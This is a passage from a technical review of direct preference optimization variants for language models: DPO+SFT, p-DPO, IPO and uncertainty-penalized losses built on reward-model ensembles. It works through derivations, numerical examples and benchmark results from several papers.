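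Here $y$ comes from the policy and $y'$ from a baseline policy, $\pi_{\rm base}$. The adversary lowers the first term by choosing a reward that scores the policy's responses below the baseline's. But a reward that contradicts the labels raises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}$. The adversary therefore assigns low rewards mainly to responses that the comparisons give little information about, where doing so has little effect on $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}$. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the trade-off between lowering the policy's reward relative to the baseline and fitting the data.

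Under the conditions discussed earlier, the maximum and minimum can be swapped. The best policy for a known reward is $\pi_r$, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. That leaves a problem in the reward alone:

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}.$$

Now replace the reward by its policy, as DPO does, using $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\rm ref})+\beta\log Z_r$. The normalizing constant cancels, and the bracket becomes $-\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\rm ref})$. Training can't change $\pi_{\rm ref}$, so that part drops out. The reward's fit to the data becomes the DPO loss, and the result is

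$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm DPO}(\pi_\theta)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big].$$

The new term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization, and others call it DPO+SFT. Developers had already combined the two losses as a practical fix, and the derivation gives a reason for doing so. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of a policy that the data cover well.

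They explain the supervised term's practical effect through the gradient. In DPO, $\beta$ changes the size of the step on each pair, but the gradient always pushes the chosen response's likelihood up and the rejected one's down. The supervised term changes that direction, counteracting any tendency of the network's shared parameters to lower both likelihoods together.

### Whose responses the policy imitates

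Up to a constant, the forward KL is the supervised loss on the reference policy's own responses, so p-DPO is DPO+SFT with the reference policy as the baseline and $\gamma=\eta\beta$. Liu and colleagues mention this option but recommend the chosen responses instead and use them in their experiments. The chosen responses also take less computation, because the DPO loss already computes their log-probabilities, while p-DPO has to sample responses from the reference policy and score them.

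The two choices can lead to very different policies. Liu and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1 for $a$, 0.5 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a rater chose $a$ over $b$. The last row adds p-DPO with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$.

| Policy | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One of DPO's many optima | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
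| DPO+SFT on the chosen response | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| p-DPO | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both methods stop DPO from drifting towards $c$, which no rater saw. p-DPO leaves $c$ at its original probability, while DPO+SFT lowers that probability to zero. DPO+SFT gives the best answer here because $a$ is the best response.

If the label were wrong, however, DPO+SFT would always produce $b$, and a larger $\eta$ would not help. Raising $\gamma$ in p-DPO moves the policy back towards the reference, but raising $\eta$ makes the policy copy the chosen response more firmly. "Pessimism" therefore means falling back on the reference policy in p-DPO and on the chosen responses in DPO+SFT. Imitating the chosen responses is sensible when they are better than what the model would write itself. That is plausible for UltraFeedback, which Liu and colleagues used in one of their two main experiments. Barla and colleagues,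 whose own ensemble method did better than DPO+SFT in their tests, point out that the dataset's responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4.

The choice of baseline also determines whether the implicit reward gap between the two responses stays finite. With the chosen response as the baseline, nothing in the loss raises the rejected response's probability, so it still goes to zero. DPO+SFT corrects where the probability goes, but it does not stop the implicit reward gap from growing.

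### The finite gap in p-DPO

For p-DPO, Proposition 5 of Fisch and colleagues gives the gap explicitly. Write $\gamma=\beta/\alpha$, so that a larger $\alpha$ means a weaker penalty, and let $\psi_w$ and $\psi_l$ be the ratios of the policy's probability to the reference policy's for the chosen and rejected responses. On one pair the loss is

$$\log\!\Big(1+\big(\psi_l/\psi_w\big)^{\beta}\Big)-\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\big(\log\psi_w+\log\psi_l\big).$$

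Hold $\psi_w$ fixed and differentiate with respect to $\log\psi_l$. The DPO part contributes $\beta\,\sigma(-g)$, where $g=\beta\log(\psi_w/\psi_l)$ is the implicit reward gap, and the penalty contributes $-\beta/\alpha$. The two balance when $\sigma(-g)=1/\alpha$, which gives

$$\log\frac{\psi_w}{\psi_l}=\frac{\log(\alpha-1)}{\beta}.$$

At $\alpha=5$, the log-ratio difference is 13.9 for $\beta=0.1$ and 1.39 for $\beta=1$. Both give an implicit reward gap of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance that the chosen response wins. Without the penalty, DPO would stop at the same gap if 80 of 100 raters had preferred that response. The penalty therefore acts as if, for every pair, one in $\alpha$ raters had preferred the rejected response.

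The proposition makes two strong simplifications. It treats a single pair, and it holds the chosen response's probability fixed, although the probabilities in a real policy must sum to one. Suppose the pair contains the only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. Optimizing both probabilities together at $\alpha=5$ still gives 13.9 for $\beta=0.1$, but it gives 1.79 instead of 1.39 for $\beta=1$. For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the formula gives a negative value, which would mean that training favours the rejected response. This artefact of holding $\psi_w$ fixed disappears when both probabilities can vary.

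The proposition makes a more consequential simplification in the KL term, which it estimates from the responses in the pair as if the reference policy had just generated them. The rejected response therefore counts fully. The exact forward KL weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, which is tiny for a long text. If that probability is $10^{-60}$ and $\alpha=5$, the balance point is an implicit reward gap of about 140, and the log-ratio difference at $\beta=0.1$ is about 1,400, which is finite but too large to matter in practice. In their experiments, Fisch and colleagues estimated the penalty from fresh samples, which will almost never include the rejected response. The penalty can then restrain the gap only indirectly, through the parameters that similar responses share. This may partly explain why p-DPO gave no benefit over the distilled methods in the length-bias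 experiment.

### Comparison with IPO

Like the simplified p-DPO, IPO gives every pair the same target log-ratio difference, usually written $1/\tau$. The two methods have equal targets when $1/\tau=\log(\alpha-1)/\beta$, but they penalize a policy differently when it misses the target. This difference matters for datasets that rank several responses to one prompt.

Suppose raters prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$, and the reference policy is indifferent between the three. IPO can satisfy both comparisons exactly by placing the log-ratios one unit apart, where a unit is $1/\tau$. The spread from $y_1$ to $y_3$ is then 2 units. Now add the comparison that these two imply, $y_3$ over $y_1$. IPO wants this difference to be 1 unit as well, which is impossible if the neighbouring responses are also 1 unit apart. With a spacing of $s$ units, the loss is proportional to

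$$2(s-1)^2+(2s-1)^2,$$

which is lowest at $s=2/3$. The spread shrinks from 2 units to 4/3. An additional piece of evidence that $y_3$ is better than $y_1$ has brought their scores closer together.

Proposition 7 of Fisch and colleagues extends this to any number of ranked responses. With $n$ responses, adding all the implied comparisons reduces the spread from $n-1$ units to $2(n-1)/n$. For ten responses, the spread falls from 9 units to 1.8, and it stays below 2 however long the ranking is.

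The p-DPO loss penalizes large gaps less heavily than IPO's does. At $\alpha=5$, with the chosen response's probability held fixed, the loss on a pair is 0.50 at the target gap of 1.39. It rises to 0.69 if the gap falls to zero, but only to 0.62 if the gap doubles. Far above the target it grows linearly, whereas IPO's penalty is quadratic and symmetric around its target. Fisch and colleagues solved the three-response problem numerically for four values of $\beta$ from 1 to 30 and six of $\alpha$ from 5 to 1,000. Adding the implied comparison changed IPO's probabilities markedly but made no visible difference to p-DPO's. The paper does not test whether this effect matters in a language model, and it cannot occur in a dataset with only one pair per prompt.

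### Gains over DPO

To test DPO+SFT, Liu and colleagues repeated the training of two public chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, with and without the supervised term, leaving the other settings unchanged. Zephyr-beta starts from a fine-tuned Mistral model and uses UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts. Zephyr-gemma starts from a fine-tuned Gemma model and uses a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. In both cases, the chosen responses kept a notably higher probability under DPO+SFT than under DPO.

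GPT-4 then judged the models' answers to held-out prompts from the same datasets. DPO+SFT beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. Each figure comes from only 150 usable judgments, so neither is statistically distinguishable from an even split.

The benchmark results are better evidence. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates against GPT-4, adjusted for length. The other tests cover school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC) and short Python programs (MBPP).

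| Test | Starting model | DPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 7.19 | 21.15 | 23.28 |
| Gemma: MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma: AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 8.35 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| Gemma: GSM8K (%) | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| Gemma: ARC, easy (%) | 75.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| Gemma: ARC, challenge (%) | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
| Gemma: MBPP (%) | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
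| Gemma: MBPP Plus (%) | 44.2 | 43.9 | 46.3 |

DPO+SFT matched or beat DPO on every test except the harder ARC questions, where it trailed by 0.2 points. On MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, the supervised term added less to the score than DPO had added to the starting model's. On GSM8K, the easier ARC questions and MBPP Plus, DPO alone changed the score by less than a point, while the supervised term added 4.6, 3.4 and 2.4 points respectively. For the last five tests, Liu and colleagues used a separate training run and a different form of the supervised term, averaged over the words of each response.

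The experiments don't show that pessimism caused the improvement, because fine-tuning on good responses, especially ones written by stronger models, can raise benchmark scores by itself. Liu and colleagues don't report two useful controls: supervised training on the chosen responses alone, and the same loss with the reference policy as the baseline.

### How much weight to give the supervised term

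The supervised term has since become common. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the developers of Meta's Llama models added it to stabilize DPO training and keep the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses it for a model that handles images, to prevent "policy collapse". That version applies a sigmoid to the log-probability before taking the logarithm, but the result is almost identical to the ordinary supervised loss because a whole response has a tiny probability.

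The main objection is that the supervised term can outweigh the DPO term. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compare how strongly each term pushes up the likelihood of the chosen response. DPO contributes $\beta\,\sigma(-g)$, which shrinks as the gap $g$ grows, while the supervised term contributes a constant, which they call $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Proposition 5). With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the supervised push is at least ten times as strong throughout training. They warn that this pulls the policy away from the reference and encourages overfitting.

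To show the effect, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, which is longer than most developers would train. Under DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell. With the supervised term, the probability of the chosen responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached zero. Both policies ended up far from the reference in KL divergence. This is what the exact optimum implies when each prompt has one chosen response.

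The objection applies much less to Liu and colleagues' settings. Cho and colleagues' settings correspond to $\eta=10$ in Liu and colleagues' notation, while Liu and colleagues used $\eta=0.005$ in their main experiments. Under their formula, the supervised push at $\eta=0.005$ starts at 1% of DPO's and overtakes it only once the implicit reward gap passes 5.3. At that weight, the term does little on pairs the policy is still learning and mainly protects the chosen responses on pairs it already ranks confidently.

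Published weights are hard to compare because some developers sum the log-probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response and others average them. Cho and colleagues' factor of ten assumes a sum. If the supervised loss is an average over a response of 200 tokens, $\alpha=1$ amounts to 0.005 per token, a tenth of DPO's initial push of 0.05. The visual study avoids averaging to keep the two terms on the same scale.

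*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that a small weight on the supervised term worked best. It tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 score at 0.03. At 0.5, the weighted supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. Since the DPO loss starts at 0.69, the supervised loss before weighting must have been about 1.4, which suggests it was averaged over tokens.

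Cho and colleagues also measured the effect on benchmarks. They tested models trained on UltraFeedback on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and models trained on a reasoning dataset on GSM8K. They compared DPO+SFT with two alternatives. DPO-Positive penalizes the policy only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. Their own method, bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with the average of its probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero can then raise the log-ratio difference by at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, and any further increase has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

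| Test | DPO | DPO+SFT | DPO-Positive | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B: IFEval | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen 7B: IFEval | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 0.5B: GSM8K | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

DPO+SFT gained less than a point on IFEval and lost about half a point on GSM8K, where Liu and colleagues had seen their largest gain. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

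## Penalizing uncertain rewards inside the DPO loss

The supervised term in DPO+SFT applies the same degree of pessimism to every pair, whether the data provide a lot of information about its responses or almost none. An ensemble of reward models can distinguish these cases because its members disagree more about some responses than others. Several methods use this disagreement to lower the rewards of individual responses, then train with a modified DPO loss.

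Barla and colleagues motivate the penalty with a case where one response has a slightly higher estimated reward than another, but its estimate is much less certain. RLHF and DPO favour the first response, although the second is the more reasonable choice.

### From several scores to one

Suppose five reward models score a response 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.1, and all five give a second response 1.5. The second response has a score of 1.5 under any sensible rule, but the first response's score depends heavily on the rule:

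| Rule | Score of the first response |
|---|---|
| Median | 1.9 |
| Mean | 1.6 |
| Mean less variance/(2β), at β = 1 | 1.31 |
| Soft minimum, at β = 1 | 1.23 |
| Mean less one standard deviation | 0.84 |
| Soft minimum, at β = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Minimum | 0.1 |
| Mean less variance/(2β), at β = 0.1 | −1.3 |

The mean and the median prefer the first response, and all the other rules prefer the second. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the median as a robust estimate, but it ignores a single outlying score, which is a mistake if that score comes from the only model to detect a problem. The choice between variance and standard deviation also matters, because doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance. A multiplier tuned for one set of reward models may therefore be far too strong for another.

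The soft minimum comes from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They treat the scores as a distribution of possible rewards and let an adversary shift weight towards the low ones. The adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original weights. With $K$ equally weighted models, the lowest total it can reach is

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}\Big),$$

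and it gets there by giving each model a weight proportional to $e^{-r_i/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, the model that gave 0.1 gets 62% of the weight in the example. At $\beta=0.1$ it gets practically all of it.

The other rules are limits or approximations of this formula. The result approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows, because shifting weight is penalized more heavily, and approaches the minimum as $\beta$ shrinks. For normally distributed rewards, the formula exactly equals the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. Coste and colleagues used this rule for their ensembles, but chose the multiplier on the variance by hand.

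With a small $\beta$, the approximation can fall far below the lowest score that any model gave. In the example, the variance is 0.58, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 2.9 and the result is −1.3. Hahami and colleagues use the sample variance, which divides by four instead of five and lowers the result further to −2.0. They point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores give poor estimates of anything beyond the mean and variance. Even the variance has a typical relative error of about 71% with five models. At the $\beta$ of 0.1 common in DPO, the exact formula seems better, because it cannot fall below the lowest score, while the approximation multiplies a noisy variance by five.

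For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the $\beta$ in the soft minimum equal to the $\beta$ that keeps the policy close to the reference, but a developer could choose them separately. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which choice trains better policies.

### Giving the scores a common zero

The worst-case objective subtracts a baseline so that the reward models share a common zero. Eisenstein and colleagues note that taking the minimum or median of the models' scores also requires a baseline for each prompt. In the next example, model A scores the first response 2 points higher than the second, while model B scores the second 1 point higher than the first. Model B also gives low scores to every response to this prompt.

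| | First response | Second response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Model B | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Minimum | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Model A, centred | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Model B, centred | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Minimum, centred | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Without centring, the minimum is always model B's reward. Subtracting each model's average reward for the prompt makes the minimum depend on both models and changes which response is preferred. The gap between the responses' mean rewards is 0.5 with or without centring. The variance does need centring, because otherwise the models' different offsets are counted as disagreement about quality.

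Eisenstein and colleagues centre the scores during training by adding a small penalty on $(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the reward model's loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which trains an ensemble of scoring layers to choose which comparisons to collect, also includes a centring term so that the variance will reflect real uncertainty.

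### Subtracting the uncertainty

Write $u(x,y)$ for the uncertainty of a response's reward, such as the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores times a chosen multiplier. The lower confidence bound is $r-u$, the estimated reward minus its uncertainty. Replacing $r$ with this bound in the RLHF objective gives the optimal policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-u(x,y))/\beta}.$$

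DPO then solves for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+u(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in ordinary DPO. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)+u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This loss is Proposition 1 in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), and Houliston and colleagues also derive it. It differs from DPO only by the margin $u(x,y_w)-u(x,y_l)$.

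The penalty on uncertain responses has a plus sign because the labels have to match the full reward $r$, while the policy should act only on $r-u$. The margin makes up the difference. Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer the chosen response, and the uncertainties are 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.2 for the rejected one. Plain DPO would settle at an implicit reward gap of 1.39. Adding the margin of $0.8-0.2=0.6$ lowers that gap to 0.79.

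The margin also changes the speed of training. The weight on each update is $\beta\,\sigma(-g_\theta-u(x,y_w)+u(x,y_l))$. At the start the implicit gap is zero, so the sigmoid is 0.50 under plain DPO and 0.35 with the margin. If the two uncertainties were swapped, the sigmoid would be 0.65, and the policy would move away from the uncertain rejected response faster than under DPO.

Houliston and colleagues worried mainly about mislabelled pairs. A good policy tends to rank such a pair against its label, and DPO makes its largest updates on pairs ranked that way. If the implicit reward gap is −2, the sigmoid that scales DPO's update is 0.88. A margin of 0.6 lowers it only to 0.80, so the correction is modest where it would be most useful.

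### When the margin does nothing

When both rewards in a pair are equally uncertain, the penalties cancel. A pair with uncertainties of 5 and 5 gets the same update as a pair with 0 and 0, even though the first pair's rewards are far less certain. This is correct under the objective, since subtracting the same amount from both rewards leaves the gap between them unchanged. But it means the method cannot reduce a pair's effect just because both of its rewards are uncertain.

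If a developer centres each model's scores by subtracting their mean over the two responses in the pair, a model with a gap of $g$ gives the responses $g/2$ and $-g/2$. The models then disagree by the same amount about both responses, so the uncertainties cancel and the margin is zero for every pair in the dataset. The per-response minimum is also no longer pessimistic. In the example above, the models' gaps were 2 and −1, and the centred minimum gave their midpoint, 0.5, instead of the lower gap. The zero point therefore has to come from something other than the pair itself, such as the average score of several responses from the reference policy. The training penalty used by Eisenstein and colleagues is a looser form of centring because the model scores each response without seeing the other, so it doesn't usually force the two uncertainties to be equal.

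Xiong and colleagues build such a reference point into their definition of uncertainty. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features $\phi(x,y)$ and use

$$u(x,y)\;\propto\;\sqrt{(\phi(x,y)-\nu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x,y)-\nu)},$$

where $\nu$ is typically the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses. The matrix $\Sigma$ adds up the products of feature differences, $(\phi_w-\phi_l)(\phi_w-\phi_l)^\top$, over the training pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity. If many pairs differ in length, for example, the data measure the value of length well, and a response that is unusual only in its length gets a small penalty. An unusual feature that rarely differs within a pair gets a large one.

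Xiong and colleagues also consider applying the penalty once to the policy's average features instead of to every response. This penalty is less severe, because deviations in opposite directions cancel in the average, and it gives a tighter error bound. But only the per-response version produces an ordinary reward, which developers can use in PPO or turn into a DPO loss. For neural networks, they describe uncertainty estimation as an open problem and point to heuristics such as ensembles.

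The more serious limitation is that, with one label per pair, the loss still has no finite optimum. A margin of 0.6 only reduces the reward gap the policy needs to reach a given loss by 0.6. If training would have stopped at a gap of 5 under plain DPO, it stops at about 4.4 with the margin, which at $\beta=0.1$ means a log-ratio difference of 44 instead of 50. Xiong and colleagues' analysis avoids the problem by limiting the length of the reward's parameter vector, which bounds every reward gap, but a neural policy trained on the loss has no such bound.

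### Finite targets for uncertain pairs

Developers can keep the penalty and get a finite optimum by using the distillation loss. The policy's implicit gap then has a fixed target,

$$\big(\bar r(x,y_w)-u(x,y_w)\big)-\big(\bar r(x,y_l)-u(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the ensemble's mean score. If the mean scores differ by 1.5 and the uncertainties are again 0.8 and 0.2, the target is 0.9. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy stops at a log-ratio difference of 9, compared with 15 without the penalty. Equal uncertainties still cancel, but the policy then stops at 15 instead of continuing forever. The soft minimum would fit into the same loss in place of $\bar r-u$.

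Houliston and colleagues also add the margin to IPO, which already has a finite target. In their version, the target for the implicit gap is one half minus the margin. With a margin of 0.6, the target becomes −0.1, so the policy would learn to disfavour the chosen response slightly. That may be right if the response is uncertain enough, but it makes the scale of the uncertainties critical. They report no results for this version.

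Another way to get a finite target is to take the worst case over how likely the label is to be wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, do this with conformal prediction, a technique that uses past errors to decide which outcomes to treat as possible. The version for pairs works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary DPO policy on some of the labelled pairs.
2. Use its implicit rewards to predict the labels of other pairs, and record how improbable each true label was under the prediction.
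3. Set a threshold that all but a chosen fraction of these labels meet.
4. For each new pair, which needs no label, check which of the two possible winners meets the threshold.
5. Train the final policy for the worst case over all reward gaps compatible with the answer.

If only one winner meets the threshold, the compatible gaps are those that give the other response a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being preferred. Let $z$ be the policy's implicit gap in favour of the predicted winner. The worst-case objective is then to maximize

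$$\log\sigma(z)-\varepsilon\max(z,0).$$

For positive $z$, this equals $(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(z)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-z)$, which is what the DPO objective would be if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of raters had disagreed. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the maximum is at $\sigma(z)=1-\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, the policy stops widening the gap $z$ at about 1.39. If both winners meet the threshold, or neither does, the best gap is zero and the objective doesn't push the policy to change the ratio.

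The method can therefore ignore a pair that is uncertain as a whole, which the additive margin cannot do. But it distinguishes only two levels of certainty and gives every pair with a clear winner the same target. It also relies on the first policy, whose confident mistakes become the final policy's targets.

Liu, Xu and colleagues ran their main test on rankings of six responses instead of pairs, using the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. With their method, the final policy's implicit rewards ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. They also used each policy to list the plausible rankings for a prompt, and the lists were 2.78% shorter with their method than with DPO at the same requested reliability. Both gains are small, and they measure how well the policy predicts rankings, not the quality of its own responses.

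### Multiplying instead of subtracting

To stop the uncertainties from cancelling, Houliston and colleagues multiply the reward by $e^{-u(x,y)/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward as before gives

$$r(x,y)=e^{u(x,y)/\tau}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)\right).$$

The two normalizing terms now have different multipliers, so they no longer cancel. The difference between them is

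$$\big(e^{u(x,y_w)/\tau}-e^{u(x,y_l)/\tau}\big)\,\beta\log Z(x).$$

Houliston and colleagues drop this on the grounds that $Z$ is often close to 1, which leaves the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(e^{u(x,y_w)/\tau}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w\mid x)}-e^{u(x,y_l)/\tau}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The dropped term isn't always small. With uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.2 again, and $\tau$ set so that an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a multiplier of 1.3, the two multipliers are 1.52 and 1.11. If half the reference policy's responses have a penalized reward of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, the dropped term is 0.18 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.08 at $\beta=0.6$, which the experiments use.

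A better justification for dropping the $Z$ term is that the preference labels determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and dropping the term amounts to choosing the constant that makes $Z$ exactly 1. The reward is then zero when the policy gives a response the same probability as the reference does, so the multiplier pulls the policy back towards the reference wherever the reward is uncertain.

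The penalty moves both positive and negative rewards toward zero. With a multiplier of 1.52, an uncertain response's reward of 1 becomes 0.66, but a reward of −1 becomes −0.66, which makes that response more likely than it would have been without the penalty. The scheme is therefore pessimistic only about responses with positive rewards, whereas subtracting $u$ lowers the reward in both cases.

At the start of training, the penalties also strengthen the updates on uncertain samples, whereas Houliston and colleagues say they weaken them. The multiplier $e^{u/\tau}$ in the gradient is never below 1. Both implicit rewards start at zero, so the sigmoid is 0.50. The push is therefore $0.50\times1.52=0.76$ on the chosen response and 0.56 on the rejected one, compared with 0.50 for each in DPO. The more uncertain response gets the stronger push.

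When both uncertainties are equal, the loss is exactly DPO with a larger $\beta$. If $\beta$ is multiplied by 1.3, the updates start 30% larger than DPO's, fall below them once the implicit reward gap passes about 1.1, and approach zero sooner. The penalty therefore makes training more cautious only after the gap has grown. If 80 of 100 raters preferred the chosen response, the policy would settle at a gap of 1.07 instead of DPO's 1.39. With hard labels, the loss still has no finite optimum.

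### Weakening the whole update

Houliston and colleagues also tried an "absolute" scheme, which adds the sum of the two uncertainties inside the sigmoid instead of their difference. This weakens the update on every uncertain pair, though it doesn't follow from a penalty on individual rewards. They propose a related scheme that uses the probability that the rejected response is actually better, given the ensemble's means and spreads. They also suggest estimating uncertainty from the policy's own output, which would make the reward models unnecessary. They give no results for either of these last two ideas.

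A more direct approach is to multiply the loss on each pair by a weight. *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) breaks each response into a small graph of claims and the links between them. To estimate a response's uncertainty, it measures how much the graph varies across several extractions and adds a measure of a checker's uncertainty about each claim. The weight is proportional to $1/(1+\bar u)$, where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty of the two responses, with a floor so that no pair drops out entirely.

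The paper also subtracts uncertainty from a reward that it adds to the implicit gap inside the sigmoid. This adds the term $u(x,y_l)-u(x,y_w)$, which has the opposite sign to the one in the lower-confidence-bound loss. On its own, this term strengthens the update when the chosen response is the more uncertain one. The conflict follows from the paper's equations, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

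The next table gives the sigmoid times any weight or multiplier at the first step, for three pairs with the same average uncertainty. The *TUR-DPO* row includes only its uncertainty terms, with its coefficients set to 1.

| Loss | Chosen 0.8, rejected 0.2 | Both 0.5 | Chosen 0.2, rejected 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Additive margin | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Multiplicative: push on chosen | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
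| Multiplicative: push on rejected | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Sum of uncertainties | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| *TUR-DPO* | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Abas and colleagues report that their method beat DPO on mathematics, question answering, summarization and dialogue with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with smaller gains on summarization. Their loss also rewards factual accuracy and well-structured reasoning, so the overall gain over DPO does not measure the effect of the uncertainty terms alone.

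*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) divides the reward gap by a noise scale learned for each prompt, the reverse of Houliston and colleagues' multiplication. A scale of 1.3 lowers the first update from 0.50 to 0.38. However, it also raises the gap at which the policy settles, from 1.39 to 1.80 when 80 of 100 raters agree and there is no other margin. The gap grows because, under the model, 80% agreement among noisy raters implies a large true difference.

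The best variant also requires larger gaps where raters expressed stronger preferences, and it adjusts for response length. When used to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it beat a matched DPO model 68.0% and 65.3% of the time on two sets of prompts. A separate reward model judged the responses, and the win rates are adjusted for ties. The variant's responses were also shorter on average, so greater length doesn't explain its wins. The gains are large, but they reflect the combined effect of three changes.

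### Houliston and colleagues' test

The direct test of the additive and multiplicative penalties is a small experiment that Houliston and colleagues presented as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogue comparisons. The uncertainties came from the five GPT-2 reward models described earlier. They tuned the settings for plain DPO and reused them for every penalized version, which if anything favours plain DPO.

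They set each penalty's strength at 10%, 30% or 50%, relative to the policy's average implicit reward. For the additive penalty, the formula doesn't match the text, because it makes a 30% penalty equal to 70% of the average. The same five reward models then scored the policies' responses to 500 test prompts. The last column covers the 50 test prompts whose original responses had the highest total uncertainty.

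| Responses from | Mean reward, 500 prompts | Mean reward, 50 uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, chosen | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Dataset, rejected | −0.151 | −0.424 |
| Fine-tuned starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive, 10% | −0.005 | −0.300 |
| Additive, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Additive, 50% | −0.015 | −0.086 |
| Multiplicative, 10% | 0.056 | −0.069 |
| Multiplicative, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |
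| Multiplicative, 50% | 0.097 | −0.222 |
| Sum, 10% | 0.032 | −0.559 |
| Sum, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Sum, 50% | 0.028 | −0.289 |

The additive penalty made almost no difference on the full set. Its best version beat DPO by 0.022, with a standard error of 0.011 on each score, and its other two versions did slightly worse than DPO. The multiplicative penalty did better at every strength, and its best version beat DPO by 0.100. It also beat DPO at every sampling temperature tested, with 200 responses at each.

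The results on uncertain prompts are erratic. The additive penalty was much better than DPO at 50% and slightly worse at 10% and 30%. The sum, which weakens updates on uncertain pairs the most, scored below DPO at every strength. The standard errors are also hard to believe, because they are nearly the same for 50 prompts as for 500. If the scores vary by a similar amount, the errors for 50 prompts should be about three times as large.

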